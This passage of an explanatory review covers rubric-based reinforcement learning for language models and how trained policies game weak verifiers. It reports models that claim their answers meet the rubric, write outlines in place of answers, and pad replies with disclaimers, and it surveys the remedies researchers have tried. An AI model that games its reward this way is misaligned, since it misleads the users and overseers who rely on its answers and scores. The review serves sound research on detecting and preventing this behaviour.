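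| Says the acidosis is severe and calls for caution | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Weight earned (out of 5.3) | | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Reward | | 0.38 | 0.49 |

Answer B correctly gets the higher reward. But Answer A meets one of the two parts of the criterion about steps. If the verifier missed the absence of the lower dose and marked the criterion as met, A would score 2.7 and receive a reward of 0.51, and training would favour the answer with the harmful dose. Even without that mistake, A gets over a third of the marks, because strengths offset weaknesses, as on Diederich's scale.

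On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, training with rubrics raised scores by up to 31% compared with training on a verifier's overall rating. The version that did best replaced the weighted sum with a single mark out of ten, which the verifier gave after reading the whole rubric, much as readers of the American state tests did. GPT-4o-mini was both the verifier in training and the judge in the evaluation, so some of the gain could have come from answers that suited that model. The classroom studies in which researchers marked essays with the students' own rubric had the same problem. On a multiple-choice science test, which gave a more independent check, the gain was up to 7%.

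Other developers soon built larger rubrics. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used language models to write the rubrics in *RubricHub*, which cover about 110,000 questions and average more than 30 criteria for each medical question. A fairly small model trained with these rubrics scored 69.3 on HealthBench, compared with 67.2 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used yes-or-no checklists to choose which of two answers a model should learn from. In early experiments, the model sometimes wrote a general overview of an answer instead of the answer itself.

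### When the verifier is wrong

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of such gains was real. Three of the researchers had also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*. Reward hacking occurs when a policy gains reward while moving away from what the reward was meant to measure. The team trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with rubrics from RubricHub.

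There were four main training runs, two in medicine and two in science. Within each subject, only the verifier differed. The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. A panel of three more advanced models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded answers from different stages of training but did not influence the training. On the original model's answers, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong verifier agreed on 92% in both subjects.

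The panel's role resembles that of Koretz's audit tests, except that the panel graded the very same answers with the very same rubrics. Any difference between its scores and the verifier's must therefore come from their verdicts. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit on 300 test questions per subject, and asked how many of these new credits the panel rejected unanimously:

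$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three judges reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}.$$

| Subject | Weak verifier, start to end of training | Strong verifier, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15% to 21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19% to 28% |

By the end of medical training with the weak verifier, nearly two-thirds of the newly credited rubric weight was for content that three better judges agreed was missing. This share showed no upward trend under the strong verifier. When the researchers repeated the weak-verifier medical run with models two and four times as large, the share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, so the problem was not limited to a very small model.

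The rate can rise even if the policy gets no better at exploiting the verifier. If the verifier makes a steady number of random mistakes that can look like new credits, those mistakes will make up a larger share of the new credits as real improvement slows. But random mistakes would not explain why the verifier's scores climbed steadily away from the panel's. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 about halfway through training and then slipped to 0.36, while the verifier's kept rising.

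HealthBench scores showed the same pattern as the panel results. Under the weak verifier, they rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain but remaining above the starting score. Under the strong verifier, they reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. The training reward did not indicate when to stop training with the weak verifier.

Mahmoud and colleagues then sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four runs into three kinds of error. The examples below illustrate each kind using the bicarbonate rubric.

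| Error | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting a criterion with several parts when the answer meets only some | 36.0% | The answer shows the steps but never notes the lower dose |
| Treating something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | The answer recommends 150 mEq, and the verifier also credits an explanation that isn't there |
| Accepting the right topic in place of the precise claim | 29.4% | The answer discusses base deficit and body weight but gives the wrong formula |

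The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. GPT-5.4 described the errors and a smaller model sorted them into types, so the exact shares may be unreliable. Human markers can make the same mistakes, for example by giving credit for empty reasons in a five-paragraph essay.

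### Answers that praise themselves

The most blatant cases come from Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*. They first trained a small model to imitate a larger one that had seen the rubrics and been instructed to maximise its score, then applied reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the verifier. One science question asked for the derivation of a formula in statistical physics. The model's answer stated that it contained the derivation, was "at least 7000 words long" and "meets the rubric criteria." The verifier gave it the maximum score of 1.000, while another model's answer that wrote out actual formulas got 0.648.

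After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for key phrases flagged 75.2% of the model's answers for claims of this kind. The researchers had the same verifier regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote the text that met each criterion. The average score across all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Some of that drop may come from the stricter standard, since answers without the phrases kept their original scores. Preparing the model differently before reinforcement learning largely prevented the problem, and the search then flagged only 1.7% of answers.

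In a separate run without the instruction to maximise the score, the model learned to write outlines. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it told the reader to "Discuss the performance implications" and provide a numerical example, and the verifier gave it 30 out of 30. Walsh and Ivan's scorer had a milder form of this weakness, giving extra marks for a promise to be respectful.

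These cases don't show which features of a verifier cause the gaming, because a real verifier has many biases at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one bias at a time. A language model scored each answer against its rubric, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise, certain words, a blessing or a particular format. The researchers tested each of four features on two sets of questions. In six of the eight runs, the reward with the bonus kept rising while the score without it fell or levelled off.

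On HealthBench, the original model scored 42.8. Ordinary rubric training raised this to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Only the bonus differed between the two training runs, so comparing them gives much better evidence of cause and effect than a rise in suspicious phrases during training. The harm may differ in size with real verifiers, whose biases could be weaker or less consistent than a bonus of 0.5.

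The policy took more than 450 steps to start exploiting the bonus for self-praise, which early in training was less common in good answers than in bad ones. It took only about 100 steps to start exploiting the bonus for the chosen words, which were about as common in good answers as in bad ones. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the policy starts exploiting a bias sooner when the rewarded feature tends to accompany good work, because training then reinforces both. If they are right, training will first exploit the features that make the most convincing proxies for quality, though the evidence comes from only six runs.

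### When the rubric leaves something out

A better verifier can't fix a bad rubric. *CARE* (2026) distinguishes loopholes in a rubric's criteria from the rubric's failure to cover some kind of bad answer. Mahmoud and colleagues studied missing coverage in the medical run with the strong verifier, where verifier errors were least likely to explain the results.

A panel of three judges compared the trained model's answers to 500 questions with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. Both methods produced a clear winner by majority vote on 432 questions, and on 304 of those the trained model won with the rubrics and lost without them.

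Without the rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. These are the averages:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. The average answer had grown from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

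Mahmoud and colleagues propose an explanation based on what the rubrics rewarded. They used a language model to classify all 12,956 criteria for the 500 questions. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight. They reward an answer for including something, such as three symptoms of a disease or advice to see a doctor. Another 8.6% went to absence-based criteria, which reward an answer for avoiding something, such as a false statement or an invented rule. The remaining criteria fit neither group.

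During training, the importance-weighted share of presence-based criteria that the answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A disclaimer is one of the easiest things to add to a medical answer because nearly the same sentence works for almost any illness.

A little arithmetic shows why such a rubric encourages long answers. Suppose a new sentence has probability $p$ of meeting a presence-based criterion of weight $w_+$, and probability $q$ of breaking an absence-based criterion of weight $w_-$. The expected change in the reward is

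$$\frac{p\,w_+ - q\,w_-}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

If the rubric doesn't penalize length, repeating an earlier sentence doesn't lower the score, and a sentence with even a small chance of meeting a criterion is worth adding. False statements can also add little penalty, because a rule against them is judged yes or no, and an answer that contains several loses no more points than an answer that contains one.

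Rubric writers can't list everything an answer should avoid. They can name the facts that belong in an answer about bicarbonate, but not every way the answer could mislead. Sadler made the same argument about essays. In one experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, removing the criteria about common pitfalls left the trained model's HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. The researchers suggest that the language model that wrote those criteria failed to anticipate the mistakes that mattered.

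### How far to trust the judges

The judges without a rubric were still prompted to rate conciseness among other qualities, to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to score a long list with several mistakes lower than a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions are sensible for medical answers, but they describe quite closely the fault that the researchers suspected. The 78.4% therefore measures preference under a different standard, and ordinary readers with no instructions might have preferred the original model less often.

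The fall in factual correctness also depends partly on length. The score was based on the number of false claims, with one or two earning a 5 and five or more earning a 1. As answers to the same question met more presence-based criteria, they tended to contain more claims, including more false ones, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. The trained model may have been about as accurate per claim as before while saying much more, though a patient would still have had more false statements to read.

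Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their reference judges are language models, which may make the same mistakes as the verifiers. They compared the judges' verdicts with those of medical and science experts on answers from older GPT-4 models. On a 100-point measure of agreement that counts passes and failures equally, the three judges scored between 79 and 82. The strong verifier scored just over 80 in both subjects, so by this test it was as good as the panel checking it. Some of its apparent errors may therefore have been the panel's, although requiring all three judges to agree makes this less likely. The weak verifier scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, and the evidence against it is firmer, particularly since HealthBench scores also fell.

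Each setting also had only one training run, so how much the results would vary between runs is unknown. The account of presence-based criteria relies on correlations. Answers grew longer as they satisfied more of these criteria, but the researchers never changed the balance of the rubric to test whether the answers would change too.

Results on HealthBench questions don't fill this gap. Absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight in HealthBench, and the trained model's overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41 on its questions. But this was the same model, trained on the same RubricHub rubrics, so HealthBench's criteria can't have influenced how it wrote, and something about the questions must explain the smaller fall.

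### A million attempts

The trained model's long answers followed a plan that suited almost any question, much like the five-paragraph essay. The model never saw a rubric during training, and each question had a different one, so it could not learn any single list of criteria. But covering more points, adding a disclaimer and formatting the answer heavily would earn some credit on most rubrics. Scorers of both the essays and the model's answers rewarded added material and seldom penalized excess, which is also how Perelman's invented facts could help an SAT essay.

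The policy got far more practice than a coached student gets. In the medical runs, it went through 12,519 questions five times and wrote 16 answers to each question on every pass, which comes to about a million graded answers in a day and a half. If a phrase raised the reward slightly more often than not, training would make it more common, even without a theory of what the verifier would reward. A weakness in the verifier that is too small or too strange for a coach to notice can therefore still affect a model's answers.

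Students can often read the rubric, a large advantage that the policy lacks. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric into the original model's instructions and asked it the medical questions again. The panel gave these answers an average of 0.75, about twice the best score the policy reached without the rubric after training with the weak verifier. The original model could already supply most of what the criteria required, but without the rubric it had no information about which points would earn credit on each question.

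The researchers tracked progress without the panel by measuring how likely the policy was to write its rubric-guided answers when it couldn't see the rubric. In all four runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, even when the verifier's score was still rising.

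## Attempts to make rubric rewards harder to game, 2025 to 2026

A testing company can send a suspect essay to a human reader, but a training run with about a million graded answers needs a defence built into the reward. Since 2025, researchers have tried adding criteria, hiding some criteria and changing how they combine the marks. Some remedies address verifiers that credit things an answer doesn't contain, and others address rubrics that leave out something important.

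It is harder to tell whether the remedies worked. If a stronger judge using the same rubric gives higher scores, the policy is probably relying less on the training verifier's mistakes. But the answers may not be better, because neither the verifier nor the judge scores what the rubric omits. Better evidence comes from questions with known answers, or from comparisons made without the rubric.

### New criteria in 2025

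One way to improve a rubric is to fill its gaps as they appear. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rubric that awards nine points for saying that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility gets the same nine points as one without it.

In one method, the current policy and an earlier version each write eight answers to a question before every update. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answers in pairs and writes new weighted criteria for differences that the rubric doesn't cover. After removing duplicates, it adds about eight new criteria to the human-written ones. Pearson similarly collects new templates for its detector.

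The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general questions and, separately, on 1,864 science and mathematics questions. The AlpacaEval columns below are for the general training and show how often a language model rated the policy's answers above a reference model's, before and after an adjustment for length. The last column is for the science and mathematics training and gives accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

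| Training reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 34.7 |
| Human-written rubric | 46.4 | 28.0 | 36.2 |
| The same, plus fixed general requirements | 44.4 | 30.3 | 36.6 |
| The same, plus new criteria (compared with original model) | 54.0 | 31.5 | 37.6 |
| The same, plus new criteria (compared with previous version) | 55.0 | 30.4 | 38.1 |

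Training with the human-written rubric seemed to help a great deal, but the gain disappeared after the adjustment for length. The new criteria still produced a gain after the adjustment, but only of two or three points. GPQA-Diamond, the check outside the rubric, has just 198 questions, so the largest advantage over the human-written rubric is about four questions.

New criteria can also contain mistakes from the answers. Rezaei and colleagues describe "This reaction is specific to CO2" as a useful detail that the limewater rubric overlooked. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion based on that detail would reward a false statement. Under its instructions, o3-mini may not add criteria from its own knowledge.

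A month later, *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) described a simpler remedy for a known trick. The researchers were training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions when it began to include claims such as "all instructions are followed" in its answers. They added two criteria to every rubric. One required a clean answer without oddities such as long self-evaluations, and the other required an answer that didn't end mid-sentence. ETS had similarly added a filter for repeated paragraphs after writers used them to fool e-rater.

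He and colleagues report that the two criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they support this with examples rather than counts. They also trained the verifier on human markers' verdicts, which raised its agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728 on a scale up to 1. They rewarded only answers that met every criterion. On their own benchmark, where o3-mini applied rubrics written by experts, the average share of answers that met every criterion rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. On IFEval, where a program rather than a judge checks whether the answer follows the instructions, the score went from 89.9 to 90.0. The original model had little room to improve on IFEval, so this result is weak evidence either way.

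The all-or-nothing reward scored 58.1%, compared with 53.6% for partial credit. This isn't surprising, because the benchmark also counts only answers that meet every criterion.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025), by Junkai Zhang and colleagues, addresses scoring at the top of the scale. If several answers meet every criterion, the rubric can't distinguish the best of them, so training doesn't favor it. The SAT reader Karin Klein had similar trouble telling a 5 from a 6. The paper's method compares strong answers with one another and refines the rubric to separate them.

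*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later tested these refined rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The rubrics picked the better answer 74.0% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics a model had written in a single attempt. But when the team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the refined rubrics, much of the gain again came with longer answers. The model's AlpacaEval score rose from 27.7 to 40.0 before adjustment for length, and from 28.9 to 31.9 after it.

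### Hiding part of the rubric

A model that starts every answer with a bulleted summary may satisfy "well-organised" on thousands of questions, whatever the rest of the answer says. In *Rubric Dropout* (August 2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues tried to make such habits earn reward less reliably without rewriting any criteria. At each training step, they left a random 30 to 50% of each question's criteria out of the reward. All 16 answers to a question were scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stayed comparable. ETS varied the instructions on GRE essay questions for a similar reason.

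The mathematics suggests why this might work. For one answer, let $\delta_k$ be the difference between its verdict on criterion $k$ and the average verdict for the 16 answers, and let $w_k$ be the criterion's weight. If training hides each criterion with probability $f$, the answer's lead over the others, $u$, has

$$\operatorname{E}[u]=(1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k, \qquad \operatorname{Var}[u]=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2.$$

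Suppose one answer leads by 6 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of six. With half the criteria hidden, both leads average 3 points, but the standard deviation is 3 for the first and about 1.2 for the second. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from the answer that is better in several ways. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

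They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, then marked the models' answers on two benchmarks with their own rubrics. These are the results for the largest model:

| Benchmark | Share of criteria hidden | Best score during training | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
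| ResearchQA | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| ResearchQA | 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Hiding criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, training with the full rubric and stopping at the best point would have produced a model ten points better than the one that hiding criteria produced late in training. Finding that point takes a better judge than the verifier, and the one the researchers used cost 20 times as much. They could still afford to use it every 20 steps, and a developer might be able to as well.

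Nearly all of the results come from single training runs. The exception is the middle-sized model in medicine. With half the criteria hidden, its first run averaged 26.2 late in training, three points above the 23.2 from ordinary training, but a repeat averaged 23.1. The researchers didn't repeat the run that showed a larger, seven-point benefit on ResearchQA.

Rubrics often state a requirement more than once, which weakens the method. One rubric, about a childhood injury called nursemaid's elbow, had three criteria on how uncommon it is in older children. If training hides each criterion independently half the time, all three are hidden together only one time in eight. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried hiding similar criteria as a block. They report gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points over hiding criteria singly. The 2.8-point gain came from the middle-sized medical model, but in an earlier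 pair of runs with the same model, hiding criteria singly scored 1.1 points higher.

The benchmark rubrics were separate from the training rubrics, and doctors wrote the ones for HealthBench-Hard. This makes the evidence stronger than regrading with the training rubric would, but a model still applied the criteria. Neither people nor a judge without a rubric compared the answers in the study.

### Grouping criteria

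A weighted sum lets easy criteria make up for a missed critical one, and *RubricHub*'s long medical rubrics give a policy many easy ones to choose from. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), published in September, proposes sorting the criteria into two to five groups and giving credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If $W_g$ is the total weight of group $g$, and $c_i$ is 1 when the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

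$$\frac{\sum_g W_g\prod_{i\in g}c_i}{\sum_g W_g}.$$

England's "secure fit" applied the same rule to a pupil's writing as a whole. Pearson gives a response no marks on any criterion if it scores zero for content.

One training question came from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The question had 32 criteria with a total weight of 233, which the new method, ProRubric, divided among four groups. Suppose that advice to go to hospital at once carries 10 of the 59 points for recognising an emergency. The table compares two invented answers. The long one covers everything except that advice, while the short one is clearly written and deals fully with the emergency but says little else.

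| Group | Weight | Long answer, weighted sum | Long answer, grouped | Short answer, either method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the emergency | 59 | 49 | 0 | 59 |
| Possible causes | 118 | 118 | 118 | 0 |
| Examinations and tests | 36 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Clear communication | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Reward | | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.34 |

Leaving out the advice lowers the long answer's score by only 0.04 under the weighted sum but by 0.25 under grouping, so grouping gives the policy a much stronger incentive to include it. The long answer still scores well above the short one, because the group scores are added together and a high score in one group can offset a low score in another.

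ProRubric also gives each group a failure clause, such as one that denies credit if the answer treats the accident as non-urgent. A language model writes the groups and clauses once, before training. In the main medical experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B three times with each reward. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then marked the answers for coverage and appropriateness. It used HealthBench's criteria for each question to mark coverage, and general criteria that doctors wrote to mark appropriateness. Training never used the general criteria, which include whether advice to seek emergency care is clear.

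| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, plus a criterion for staying in scope | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| One overall mark for the same criteria | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

ProRubric recovered more than a third of the appropriateness lost in training with the weighted sum, but the untrained model still scored far higher. A single overall mark did as well as ProRubric in medicine but helped much less in science. Adding one criterion to the ordinary rubric, which required the answer to stay in scope and suit the person asking, also did nearly as well. However, that criterion closely resembled what the appropriateness test measured, so some of its success is teaching to the test. Making the answers 42% shorter hardly helped,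 which suggests length was not the only problem.

Results on measures other than the rubric are less encouraging. On MedQA, a multiple-choice medical test, training with the weighted sum lowered accuracy from 65.2% to 62.6%, while ProRubric left it almost unchanged at 65.1%. Two language models also compared answers without seeing a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric's model over the untrained one in about two-thirds of the pairs with a clear winner, but GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model in 80%, and no human readers settled the disagreement.

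Imitation worked better than any of these rewards on the appropriateness test. The researchers trained the same model to copy answers, each chosen from a set of six for its top rubric score. The model's appropriateness rose to 66.3, and its HealthBench score was about the same as ProRubric's. This method also uses the rubric, but the model only copies the chosen answers and can't search for new ways to raise its score. Its accuracy fell on other tests, for example, from 65.2% to 59.5% on MedQA.

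### Repairing the rubric

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, October 2026) tested whether verifiers withhold credit when required content is missing. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion, deleting everything the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited answers, and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only general statements that the criterion didn't require, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. Some deletions may have left traces of the required content, but whether GPT-4o-mini gave credit evidently depended very little on that content.

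In MetaRubric, the verifier gives an answer three scores on each criterion, for whether it satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether it supports its claims. The answer's credit for that criterion is the lowest of the three. Between stages of training, the method gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy often fails. It also rewrites ambiguous criteria. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". A revision must keep the original meaning and bring the verifier into closer agreement with a panel of stronger judges on answers set aside for testing.

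The main outside check is PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with known answers of yes, no or maybe. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 44.2% to 70.0% with ordinary rubric training and to 76.8% with MetaRubric. But another training algorithm reached 76.6% with a fixed rubric, so most of MetaRubric's advantage over ordinary training could be achieved without repairing the rubric. The training rubrics also had a criterion for the correct answer, so accuracy is a good check on the verifier but gives little evidence of whether the rubric left anything out.

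Fan and Yoon also trained a new Qwen3-4B model with the final version of the repaired rubric. It scored 9.04 on the accuracy part of HealthBench-Hard, compared with 13.02 for the full method and 10.56 for ordinary training with the original rubric. They suggest that the revisions helped because each one matched the policy's mistakes at that stage. If so, a developer can't simply reuse the repaired rubric for another model. Each setting had only one run, though, so the differences could be partly due to chance.

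RubricArmor, also from October, repairs the rubric before training begins. One language model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but still fail the task. In one example, the answer names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and a rubric that checks only the capital gives it full marks. A separate judge, which can't see the rubric, checks whether the fault is real and serious. If it is, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves. The process runs for up to seven rounds. ETS's 2001 study of e-rater took much the same approach.

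The repaired rubrics picked the better answer in 77.1% of test pairs, about three percentage points more than the rubrics from *Chasing the Tail*. Some of these pairs had an objectively correct answer, so the test didn't rely only on a judge's preferences. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible faults instead of writing out bad answers. In one set of tests, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7, so the improvement didn't come from adding many requirements.

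None of the answers in this test were written to exploit the repaired rubrics, so the test has the same limitation as e-rater's agreement with readers on ordinary essays. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also used the rubrics to train three models. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 33.6 on AlpacaEval, adjusted for length, compared with 31.9 for *Chasing the Tail* and 28.9 for the original model. This comparison did not use the training rubrics, but GPT-4.1 did the judging, with no human raters.

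The team calls its evidence about reward hacking indirect because it didn't measure how often the trained models exploited the rubrics. The attacking model has only seven rounds to find weaknesses, while a policy in training has many more attempts to find the ones the attacker missed.
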